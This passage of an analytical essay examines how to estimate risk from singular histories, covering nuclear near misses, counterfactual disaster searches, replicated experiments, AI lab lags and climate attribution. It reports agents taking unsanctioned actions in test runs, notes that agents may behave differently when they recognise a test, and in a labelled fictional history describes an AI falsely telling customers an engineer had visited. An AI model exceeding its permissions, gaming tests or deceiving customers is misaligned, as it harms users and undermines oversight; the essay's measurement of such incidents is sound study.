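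The figure of 44.3% covers the crises and mishaps that happened. Lundgren also calculates an expected risk, which allows for the possibility of more or fewer of them. He assumes that from 1976 both sides were under pressure to launch as soon as they detected an attack. No major crisis took place in those years, but he estimates that another Cuban missile crisis then would have carried a 36.9% chance of nuclear war, compared with 14.1% in 1962. Including the risk of such a crisis, and of a conventional world war turning nuclear, raises his total to 60.9%.

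Lundgren tested these results by halving or doubling each of his main assumptions. Changing them all in the optimistic direction lowered his central estimate from 44.3% to 7.3%, and changing them all in the pessimistic direction raised it to 91.2%. He argues that 44.3% is still the best estimate from his model and evidence. That may be so, but the range is wide enough to include most of the opinions people held before the calculation.

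Lundgren's 44.3% works out to about 1.3% a year, close to Hellman's 1%. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both men rely on Kennedy's estimate, and Lundgren took the Kennedy and Bundy figures from Hellman's 2008 paper.

### Fourteen scenarios and no number

Baum and colleagues go further than Hellman and Lundgren in listing the ways a nuclear war could start, but they decline to estimate how likely it is. Their model has 14 scenarios in two groups. In one group, a state believes it faces a serious threat and deliberately strikes first. In the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and retaliates against nothing. The total rate is

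rate of nuclear war = (threats per year × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs of attack per year × chance that one leads to "retaliation")

Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. Estimating a probability from the list requires judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. One of their examples of this disagreement is the submarine B-59, which some accounts say was never close to firing. They conclude that any estimate at this stage would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong.

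In their model, multiplying the average number of false alarms by the average chance of escalation understates the risk, because tension between two countries makes alarms more frequent and makes leaders more likely to believe them. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm, with one alarm a year that has a 0.01% chance of escalating. In the tenth year there is a crisis, with five alarms that each have a 1% chance of escalating. The true average risk is about 0.5% a year. Multiplying the average number of alarms (1.4) by the escalation chance averaged over the years (0.11%) gives 0.15%, less than a third of the true figure. Hellman similarly says that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk since 1955.

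The list of incidents is also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that governments still classify many records, so there were presumably more close calls than we know about. He suggests that a better list could help set a lower limit on nuclear risk. But journalists and historians may mainly uncover the most alarming cases. If so, the known list has too few incidents, and the chance of escalation estimated from it is too high for the missing ones.

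### Luck or working safeguards

The think tank Chatham House examined near misses using declassified documents and interviews, and concludes that the world has been lucky. It argues that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), adds that people tend to leave luck out of the lessons they draw. Once a crisis has ended peacefully, officials and scholars look for the good decisions that ended it. They find some, because there usually were some, and become more confident that leaders can control the next crisis. That confidence is unjustified if those decisions would not have been enough without luck.

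The analyst Bruno Tertrais disagrees. According to Baum and colleagues, he argues that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. On this view, a duty officer who recognises a false alarm within minutes is doing his job, and dozens of alarms without a war show that the system works.

We can use Alan Phillips's estimates to check how strongly the safe endings support this view. Phillips, whose list of mishaps Lundgren used, estimated that the two sides had about forty mishaps between them, and that each could have had a 1% or even a 10% chance of causing nuclear war.

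| Escalation chance per mishap | Probability that all 40 end safely | Probability of at least one war in another 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% |
| 1% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The safe endings are strong evidence against Phillips's higher figure, favouring 0.1% over 10% by 65 to one, and Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow lets us count them in full. But they favour 0.1% over 1% by only 1.4 to one. At 0.1% per mishap the safeguards are good, while at 1% the next forty mishaps carry a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. Tertrais and Pelopidas could not tell from the number of near misses which of these two figures is right.

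How far each incident progressed is better evidence of risk than the number of incidents. American procedure sends a missile warning through a series of conferences, each involving more senior people, and the last one briefs the president. Suppose 1,000 alarms led to 30 conferences at the next level and one at the level above, without a war. Each stage would have stopped about 97% of the alarms it received, and there would still be a stage left. If ten alarms had instead led to eight conferences at the next level and seven at the top, also without a war, the early stages would have stopped few alarms and safety would have depended on the last decision.

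What stopped each incident also matters. A working safeguard should stop similar incidents again, whoever is on duty. We could test this with unannounced drills that put many officers in Petrov's position and record how many pass the warning on. If 95 out of 100 recognised the false alarm, Petrov would look like a typical officer in a sound system, but if only five did, the Soviet Union was lucky he was on duty that night. For B-59, historians would need the Russian documents on the submarine mission, many of which are still secret, to tell whether the incident was stopped by a safeguard, such as a standing rule that required Arkhipov's consent, or by luck, such as a blocked stairway.

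Even a good estimate of the chance of escalation in 1962 or 1983 would not give us the chance today. After the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments, so the same misunderstanding might be easier to clear up now. Weapons, warning systems and leaders have also changed, and some of these changes may have made a mistake more likely.

### Making a past event worse

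Near misses are limited to events in which somebody noticed the danger. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, proposed a way to learn more from the historical record. After a bad event, people usually imagine how it could have gone better. Woo instead considers *downward counterfactuals*, which are versions of a past event with a worse outcome. He argues that deliberately searching for them can reveal disasters that nobody has thought to prepare for.

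The search works roughly like this:

1. Choose a real event, including one that did little damage.
2. List the things about it that could easily have been different, such as its timing, its location or how people responded.
3. Change one of them for the worse and work out the new losses, using the same models that insurers use for future disasters.
4. Keep that change, make another, and continue until the outcome is extreme or the story is no longer credible.
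5. Estimate how probable each change was, so that the result can inform a calculation of risk.

The earthquake that struck Nepal on 25 April 2015 shows how we can imagine a worse outcome and estimate its probability. It killed almost 9,000 people and destroyed about 25,000 classrooms, which were empty because schools in Nepal close on Saturdays. We only have to move the earthquake to school hours to make the outcome worse. Earthquakes are equally likely at any hour of the week, and schools open for about six hours a day, six days a week, or 36 of 168 hours. The chance that the earthquake would strike during lessons was therefore about 21%, or a little less if we allow for holidays. An engineer could estimate the deaths from the number of pupils and the way the buildings collapsed.

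This calculation shows that Nepal's schools were much more dangerous than the number of pupils who died in them suggests, and the same would be true of similar schools in other countries. It doesn't show how often large earthquakes happen, so estimates of the yearly risk still depend on geology.

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a harder case. This coronavirus disease has killed about a third of known patients. In May 2015, a man brought it to South Korea from the Middle East and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors identified it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. One patient infected about 80 others, mostly in and around a crowded emergency room in Seoul.

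Some ways of making this outbreak worse stay close to the facts. Doctors could have taken another week to recognise the disease, or a second very infectious patient could have sat in another crowded emergency room. Hospital records would help us estimate how likely these changes were. A much worse version has the virus spread easily outside hospitals. If each patient infects *R* others on average and *R* is below 1, one imported case leads to this many cases in total:

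average outbreak size = 1 / (1 − *R*)

An *R* of 0.7 gives about three cases, 0.9 gives ten and 0.99 gives a hundred. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until people change their behaviour or too few are left to infect. A small change in the virus could therefore have turned a hospital outbreak into a pandemic, but the record of 2015 does not show how likely that change was. To estimate that likelihood, we would need to know which mutations make the virus more contagious and how often they appear.

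Searching for worse outcomes is still useful without that probability. South Korea changed its rules after 2015 so laboratories could get emergency approval for new tests, which helped it respond quickly when a different coronavirus arrived in 2020. A hospital can also decide to separate coughing patients from others in the waiting room without knowing the chance of a pandemic to within a factor of ten.

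### Stories without probabilities

The main danger of Woo's method is that a writer can easily imagine the first four steps and leave out the fifth. With enough changes, a writer can make almost any event end in catastrophe, and each change can sound plausible even when the whole story is very unlikely. This effect can be strong. After Tetlock and Lebow's experts considered violent endings to the Cuban crisis one by one, the probabilities they gave to the ways it could have ended added up to more than 100%.

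Searching only for worse outcomes is deliberately biased, which is fine for finding weaknesses but not for judging whether we have been lucky. The Nepal earthquake came at midday, when many villagers were outdoors, so a night-time earthquake could have killed more of them in their homes. But the earthquake could also have been weaker or struck a less populated area. To say that Nepal was lucky, we would have to compare the real death toll with the whole range of possible ones, weighted by probability.

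One precaution is to choose the range of changes to an event before looking at the losses they would cause. For an earthquake, that could mean drawing the hour at random from the whole week, and for a hurricane, using the tracks that forecasters considered possible three days before landfall. The share of those versions with a very high death toll is then a real estimate of how likely such a toll was, though only as good as the model behind it. Ranges like this are rarely available for new technologies or political crises. For example, no forecast published before the Cuban missile crisis covered how a submarine captain would react to searchlights.

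### AI runs that can be repeated

Researchers can start an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, on the same task again and again, which they cannot do with a submarine crew. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that agents had taken 19 actions they had no permission to take, in 10 of 122 runs.

We know of dozens of nuclear incidents but not how many comparable situations passed without one, so we cannot calculate a rate. Here, 10 of the 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15% would fit the result. More runs would narrow that range, but historians cannot rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis to estimate how likely each outcome was.

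The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have landed in about 18 different runs, so they were clustered. Perhaps some tasks provoked more of these actions, or an agent that had taken one was more likely to take another. In either case, we should not treat the 19 actions as 19 separate near misses.

An unsanctioned action is also not necessarily a near miss. An agent that reads a file it was told to leave alone has broken a rule, but the action may have no way of leading to serious harm. To turn the 8.2% into an estimate of risk, we would again need the chance that such an action escalates. For AI, researchers can measure part of that chance by letting a run continue inside a simulated network to see what the agent does next, or by removing one safeguard at a time and counting how often the others hold. They can still only guess how people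 outside the simulation would respond.

We also can't apply the test failure rate directly to deployment, the everyday use of AI systems by companies and the public. Testers often choose tasks that make failure more likely, because they would learn little from runs without failures. Real users may give an agent more or less access than testers did, and may watch it less closely. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, which could make the test rate too low. Because these differences could bias the test rate in either direction, we can't tell whether the real rate is higher or lower.

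The error could be very large. Suppose people start a million agent runs a day. At the test rate, 82,000 of them would include an unsanctioned action. If ordinary tasks were a thousand times less likely to produce one, there would be 82. A company would need to check a large random sample of its own runs to find out which figure was closer, because at the lower rate only about one run in 12,000 would include such an action.

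A rising number of reported incidents is hard to interpret for another reason:

reported incidents = runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that someone detects and reports

Suppose a company runs the same number of agents in two successive years. In the first year there are 100 incidents and its monitors catch 10% of them. In the second year there are 50, but better monitors catch 40%. Reports double from 10 to 20 even though incidents halve. Reports can also rise because people use agents more, because a new law requires disclosure, or because one widely reported case makes others check their records. So a year with many AI incidents in the news could be more dangerous than the year before, or people could simply have caught and reported more of the incidents.

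Companies could separate these explanations by having the same reviewers check a fixed number of randomly chosen runs every month, or by applying this year's monitors to last year's saved records. They could also estimate how many incidents go undetected, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one monitor catches 12 incidents, a second catches 10, and 6 of those are the same incidents. The second monitor caught half of the first one's incidents, so if the two work independently, it probably caught about half of all incidents. Its 10 incidents then imply a total of about 20. Together the monitors found 16, so they both missed about four. The estimate will be too low if both monitors tend to miss the same kinds of incident, as two monitors built on the same AI model might.

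## Processes that really did run more than once

Researchers can rerun one AI agent on one task as often as they like. Rerunning a long process in which thousands of participants affect one another is much harder, but a few research groups have managed it. History also contains some accidental repeats, in which people worked on the same problem without knowing about each other. Comparing several runs lets us check how much we can learn about the rest from any one of them.

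### Eight versions of one music chart

The first Harry Potter book sold millions of copies after eight publishers had turned it down. Fans and sceptics can disagree about whether it succeeded because it was what readers wanted or because it was lucky. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, point out that we could settle the argument by rerunning history several times from the day of publication.

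Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. Over two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listened to songs, rated them and downloaded the ones they wanted. In each experiment, about 1,400 visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

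The first experiment showed the songs in random order, and the second listed them by popularity. The change raised a visitor's chance of listening to the most popular song from about 20% to almost 50%.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts wrote, in a passage quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another. Success still depended partly on a song's appeal, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its share of downloads among people who could not see the counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

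The level of inequality varied much less between worlds than which songs succeeded. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. When Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, they found similar inequality but different winners. A ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came sixth in one of the new worlds and fifth in the other.

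Someone who had seen only one of these worlds could have predicted that any other would have a few big hits and many failures. They could not have known that the hits would be different songs, because measuring how much worlds differ takes at least two. They would probably also have overestimated how predictable the winners were. Salganik and colleagues note that when people can see one another's choices, they seem to agree more about music, so success looks predictable in retrospect even though it is harder to predict in advance.

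### Twelve populations of bacteria

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether anything like humans would evolve again if we could replay the tape of life, and he regretted that nobody could do the experiment. Richard Lenski began a small version of it in 1988. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that he founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor and kept them under identical conditions, fed on glucose. Every day the laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid. Every 500 generations it freezes a sample, which it can later revive.

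The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All grew faster and evolved larger cells. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski reports that a typical population's fitness, meaning how well it competes against the ancestor, rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations. The fitness of any two populations typically differed by only a few percent. Mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same point in the gene.

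The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, or about 15 years, one population evolved the ability to eat it, and its cell count rose several-fold. None of the other eleven had done so after 65,000 generations.

The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have needed several mutations, so that it was possible only in a population that already had the earlier ones. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's past and letting them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If a single rare mutation was enough, citrate use should have been about equally likely to evolve from any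 starting point. According to the later review by Blount and colleagues, it reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so it probably depended on at least one earlier mutation.

Competition also mattered. Blount and colleagues describe evidence that using citrate would have given even the original bacteria a slight advantage. But in the early years, mutants that were much better at using glucose were spreading, and a rare citrate user could not have competed with them. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, likewise conclude that the innovation depended on "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides".

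The result also depends on the conditions in the flasks. Other researchers have since obtained more citrate-using mutants, although Blount and colleagues say that this took prolonged and intense selection for that one ability. The critics Minnich and Hovde (2025) say in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that the lack of further cases in Lenski's flasks has made the result look contingent. Both findings can be correct, because citrate use can be rare when glucose arrives every day and much more likely when citrate is almost the only food. A claim that something was unlikely should therefore specify the conditions as well as the starting date.

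Suppose we had only one of the twelve flasks. We would have reached roughly the right conclusion about fitness whichever flask it was. For citrate, we would have inferred from the odd flask that *E. coli* eventually evolves the ability to eat it, and from any of the others that it never does. We could not have known from a single flask that fitness was the repeatable feature and citrate use the unusual one. Even with all twelve, the odds of evolving citrate use remain uncertain, because one success in twelve is compatible with a true chance anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

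Replays can also show that an apparent fluke was the likely result. In another of the twelve populations, one lineage drove out a rival that had been fitter early on. When researchers replayed the contest from early samples, they found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce very helpful mutations, which gave them better prospects from the start despite their lower fitness. A historian with only the original record might have attributed the win to luck.

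Different histories do not always lead to different results. In another experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and gave them a different sugar, maltose. The bacteria varied greatly in how well they grew on it at first, but most of that difference had disappeared after 1,000 generations. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies and found that repeatable results were common, at least for broad features such as fitness. They also concluded that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have evolved apart. For example, woodpeckers use their beaks to dig grubs out of wood, while the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, uses its fingers.

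### Several inventors, one invention

Nobody can rerun a society's history, but separate inventors sometimes produce the same thing at about the same time. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* describes how Alexander Graham Bell's telephone filing reached the patent office on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray's. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. If Bell had failed to file that day, we would probably still have had telephones.

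The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 cases of independent invention in 1922. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" they asked. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

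The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are focused on the problem. He also thought lists of multiple discoveries leave out many cases, because scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes first.

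However, coincidences would also occur if each discovery were a matter of luck. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared researchers to blindfolded people reaching into a tree for apples. With 1,000 people and 1,000 apples, some people will grab the same apple, and many apples will stay on the tree. Suppose that each possible discovery has an average of *μ* independent discoverers within some period, and that only chance decides who finds what. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution:

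chance that nobody makes the discovery = e^(−*μ*)

chance that exactly one person does = *μ*e^(−*μ*)

| Average number of discoverers (*μ*) | Possible discoveries that nobody makes | Share of actual discoveries with two or more discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

The last column also gives the share of discoveries that would still have happened within the period if one of their discoverers had not existed. In the first row that share is only 10%, yet 10,000 possible discoveries would produce about 175 multiple discoveries, more than Ogburn and Thomas found. A long list of multiple discoveries could therefore exist even if most discoveries each depended on a single person.

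We can't tell which row is closest to the truth without knowing how many discoveries had only one discoverer, and a list of multiple discoveries leaves those out. The count of multiples also omits Merton's abandoned projects, which makes it too low. It is too high if the inventors had heard of each other's work, or if someone has counted quite different machines as the same invention. For example, five men have a claim to the steamboat, but their designs were not all the same.

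The timing of repeated inventions is better evidence for inevitability than their number. If several people invent the electric railway soon after electric motors become available, the lack of motors was probably what had held it back. But those inventors all already had motors and railways. Their inventions suggest that the electric railway was likely given the technology of the 1830s, but they are not evidence about whether someone in 1400 should have expected electric motors.

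### Farming in separate parts of the world

To test convergence from an earlier starting point, we need societies that had been out of contact for much longer. People reached the Americas well before anyone farmed, and rising seas then cut them off from Asia. People in the Middle East were growing wheat and barley by about 10,500 years ago, and people in Mexico were growing maize by about 9,000 years ago. Farming also began independently in China and New Guinea, among other places.

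Farming began separately in Mexico and the Middle East. Nobody in Mexico could have copied it from the Middle East, so its invention can't have depended on one brilliant person or one lucky accident. This is stronger evidence of convergence than the invention of the telephone by both Bell and Gray, who lived in the same country and worked with the same telegraph equipment.

The separate societies still had a cause in common. Humans had lived for more than 200,000 years without farming, and then, after the last ice age ended, several groups took it up within a few thousand years of one another. The warmer and steadier climate probably made farming practical in many places at once. If so, the separate origins show what people tend to do in a climate like ours, but not what would have happened if the ice age had continued.

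The pace also varied. In eastern North America, people domesticated sunflowers and other local plants only about 5,000 years ago, more than 5,000 years after farming began in the Middle East. So an invention can be very likely to happen eventually even though its date could vary by thousands of years. In most of the world, farming arrived from somewhere else, so we can't tell whether or when the people there would have invented it themselves.

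### AI laboratories a few months apart

AI laboratories also tend to reach similar results at similar times. One way to measure the gap between them is to compare closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points.

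Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may make those models perform worse than they should.

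A lag in months can also understate the distance to the newest model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the blogger yaroslavvb calculates that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model was 9 points ahead on the index he used. Epoch's figures differ in the same direction. At the 15.5 points a year Epoch measured after April 2024, an 8-point gap is about six months of progress.

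The lag between closed and open models was sometimes much longer in the past. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

Short lags between AI laboratories suggest that removing one would not delay AI much. If the leading laboratory had closed last year and its nearest rival was four months behind, the rival would presumably have reached the same point four months later. The delay could be shorter, because the closed laboratory's staff, customers and chips would have gone to its competitors.

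But the same reasoning implies that, because open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, progress would have been only four months slower without any of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is hard to believe, because developers of open models learn a great deal from those companies. They can read the companies' papers, hire their former employees and train on the answers that closed models give. Even when a company keeps its method secret, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, others learn from its results that the problem can be solved.

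If visitors to different Music Lab worlds had compared notes, the worlds would no longer have been separate histories, so Salganik and colleagues flagged data that such contact might have affected and left it out of the analysis. Most AI laboratories, however, are in contact with each other, so they would produce similar results even if progress depended heavily on whichever one was in front.

A simple model shows why the lag can't settle the matter. Suppose a follower is *L* months behind the leader, and that without anyone to learn from it would progress at a fraction *s* of the leader's pace. If the leader disappears, then *T* months later AI will be behind where it would have been by

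delay = *L* + (1 − *s*) × *T*

With a lag of 4 months, the delay after two years is 4 months if the follower needs no help (*s* = 1), 10 months if *s* is 0.75, and 16 months if *s* is 0.5. We would observe the same 4-month lag today in all three cases.

Better evidence about *s* would come from work that a laboratory did before it could have learned of a rival's success. Dated notebooks and internal test results could show whether other companies were already close to o1-preview's method in the summer of 2024. If several were, the method's arrival that year depended little on OpenAI, but if they all started work after the announcement, the four months mainly measure how fast they can copy.

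Laboratories also share suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A chip shortage could slow every laboratory at once without changing the lag between them. Chips are a shared influence on the laboratories, as the climate was on the origins of farming. Similar progress at different laboratories can show that progress does not depend on any one of them, but not that it would continue without something they all need.

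The laboratories' shared starting point limits the conclusion further. Today's leading laboratories all inherited the transformer, the internet's text and a decade of investment in neural networks. The close race between them is evidence that AI's pace over the last few years was likely given that inheritance. It is much weaker evidence that the pace was already likely in 2012, because the laboratories did not develop independently from that point.

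### The same invention at different levels of risk

Even if an invention is inevitable, its danger may depend on how people build it. Nuclear power may have been close to inevitable by 1950, but building reactors without containment was a choice. American and Soviet engineers both built nuclear power stations, but to different designs. When part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a strong containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building, and the fallout spread across Europe.

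Convergence can add to the risk because it gives more people the chance to make a mistake. Suppose that any laboratory that builds a certain kind of AI system has a 2% chance of a serious accident. If only one laboratory builds it, the risk is 2%. If five do, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. The technology is also harder to stop when one laboratory can easily replace another.

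A single laboratory's choices can still matter when its rivals are close behind. If a company gives its strongest cybersecurity model only to vetted users, the lag that Epoch AI measured suggests that a downloadable model will have similar skills six or seven months later. The company can't do much to change that date, but software makers could use those months to repair the flaws the model exposes, so the same capability would do less harm once everyone has it.

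## Simulated and written alternative histories

When a process has run only once, we can still simulate other runs on a computer or write them as stories. Simulation works best in climate science, where much of the simulation is physics that researchers can check.

### Weather in a world without warming

To find out how much human-caused warming contributed to a heatwave, climate scientists first define the event exactly, for example as an average temperature above 38°C over three days in one region. They then estimate the probability of such an event in a given year, both in the actual climate (*p*₁) and in a climate without human-caused warming (*p*₀).

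Nobody can observe today's weather in that second climate, so scientists simulate it. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Running it many times from slightly different starting conditions gives an *ensemble*, a set of runs with the same climate but different weather. One ensemble uses today's greenhouse gas levels and another uses pre-industrial levels. The share of simulated years containing the event estimates *p*₁ in the first ensemble and *p*₀ in the second. Scientists also make a separate estimate from temperature records by working out how extreme heat has changed as the world warmed.

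They usually report one or both of these figures:

probability ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

attributable fraction = 1 − *p*₀ / *p*₁

If *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₀ is 0.02, the ratio is 5 and the fraction is 0.8. Over a century, the actual climate would produce ten such heatwaves on average, and the climate without warming would produce two. Warming therefore accounts for eight of the ten, although no one can tell which ones.

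The result also depends on the number of runs. With 100 independent simulated years of each climate, we would expect ten events in one and two in the other, and the true ratio could be from about 1 to 20. With 1,000 years of each, the range shrinks to about 3 to 8. More runs would narrow the range further, but they would not correct an error in the model.

A recent example is *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave*, by World Weather Attribution, an international network of researchers. The study found that temperatures like those of the January 2026 heatwave now occur about once every five years in the region, and that climate change made them about five times more likely and 1.6°C hotter. So *p*₁ is about 0.2 and *p*₀ is about 0.04, or once in 25 years.

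The ratio becomes unstable when the event is very rare in the cooler climate. If 1,000 simulated years contain no such event, *p*₀ could be anywhere from zero to 0.003. With *p*₁ at 0.10, the ratio could then be any number above 33, although the attributable fraction is at least 0.97. Scientists often describe such cases in words rather than with a ratio. According to ClimaMeter (2026), the same network concluded that heat like that of June 2026 in Europe would have been "virtually impossible" in June 1976.

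The simulated climate is as unobservable as a history without the transformer, but scientists have two good reasons to trust it. Much of the model is physics that holds in both the real and simulated climates. Energy is conserved, for example, and laboratories have measured how much infrared radiation carbon dioxide absorbs. Scientists have also tested their models on events not used to build them. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA calculated that the haze would cool the world by about half a degree by late 1992, which is roughly what happened.

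Other parts of the models are approximate. Most clouds are smaller than a model's grid cell, so modellers represent them with simplified rules. For the Australian heatwave, World Weather Attribution reports that climate models showed a systematically smaller change in likelihood and intensity than the observations. Researchers could find this discrepancy because the world has already warmed by 1.3°C, which gives them a real change to compare with the simulated one.

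Researchers can also estimate the effect of warming without simulating a cooler world. *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave*, by the French climate laboratory LSCE, compared similar patterns of air circulation in 1950–1987 and 1988–2025. This shows how much hotter the same kind of weather has become, but not how often it occurs. The method works because the atmosphere keeps returning to similar patterns, whereas AI has no comparable collection of similar years.

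### Altering history to test a trend

Many forecasts about AI simply extend a past trend, without any account of what causes it. Stuart Armstrong, who studies risks from AI, proposed a way to test such forecasts in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. We imagine a different history, consistent with what we know about how the world works, and try to separate the trend from the outcome that it is supposed to predict. We can do this in two ways:

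1. Change the trend, and with it the prediction, while the real outcome stays the same.
2. Change the real outcome while the trend and the prediction stay the same.

Armstrong takes it as a strong sign that a model does not work if it is easy to imagine a history that changes the outcome but not the model's inputs, or the inputs but not the outcome. His simplest example is a claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther's 95 theses of 1517. A huge asteroid hitting the English Channel would have prevented that outcome without changing the events of 1517. Alternatively, someone like Luther could have appeared in 1217 and been ignored or burned. The rest of history might then have continued much as before, but the model would have predicted Western dominance by 1617.

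A defender could reply that "unless an asteroid hits" was implied, and that the theses mattered because Europe had printing presses by then. Armstrong welcomes such replies because they make hidden assumptions explicit.

He then tests a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats the arrival of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of accelerations. Hanson uses the gaps between them and the growth rates that followed to predict another acceleration about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, with an economy that doubles every week or two. Hanson thinks this would require minds that people can copy, either AI or emulations, which are working computer copies of human brains.

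Armstrong thinks the trend could easily have been different. A worse climate could have delayed farming almost indefinitely, more nutritious crops could have brought it forward, and industry might have started in ancient Greece. Each change would have given Hanson different dates to extrapolate from, without making brains any easier or harder to copy.

The outcome is just as easy to change. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and slice, and scientists might have emulated them by the 1960s or 1970s. A more delicate brain could have made emulation impossible. The dates of farming and industry would be the same in either case, so Hanson's prediction would be too. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's model fails, and that Ray Kurzweil's similar law of accelerating returns fails for much the same reasons.

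Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance, passes this test. Armstrong imagines Intel going bankrupt early or nobody discovering photolithography, the process that prints circuits on chips, but he doesn't think either would clearly have stopped the doubling.

One reader objected that moving the Industrial Revolution to ancient Greece would shorten the farming era only from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might shift Hanson's prediction by a decade, well within its margin of error. The same reader doubted that Greece could have industrialised without cheap coal or joint-stock companies. Another thought the test mostly reflects how many cases each model is based on, which he put at one for Luther, four for Hanson and about 25 for Moore's law.

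The first objection shows that the test needs to measure how much a change affects a prediction, because shifting a prediction slightly is different from ruining it. Moore's law may have passed the test because Armstrong didn't know which changes would break it, since he says that nobody really knows what causes it. In 2015, Intel said that its doubling time had slipped from two years to about two and a half.

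The test is still useful for trends in AI. Extrapolating from the same time horizon with the slower doubling time METR measured on its old tasks would put a horizon of one working month about three months later, but it would not make AI systems any less capable.

### A history without early warnings about AI

A written history can follow a single change year by year. In one such story, Eliezer Yudkowsky never speaks to Nick Bostrom or the founders of the leading AI companies, nobody outside science fiction takes human-level AI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

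Progress is slower at first because companies take years longer to buy chips and build data centres, although neural networks still win the 2012 image-recognition contest. Language models arrive in 2021 as a dull cloud service for office work. Hardly anyone trains them on human preferences, because customers are expected to handle bad answers themselves. In 2025, a telecom company's system learns to close complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises and buys more monitoring software.

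Then progress speeds up. Large companies discover the benefits of scale when computing is already cheap, and by 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on much larger models, which they immediately use internally. By 2028, automated systems make many decisions in logistics and finance. People have begun to take safety seriously, but it may be too late.

The author warns that none of this is evidence. He uses the story to challenge an assumption he considers equally fictional, that AI would have developed more slowly without those founders, leaving more time to make it safe.

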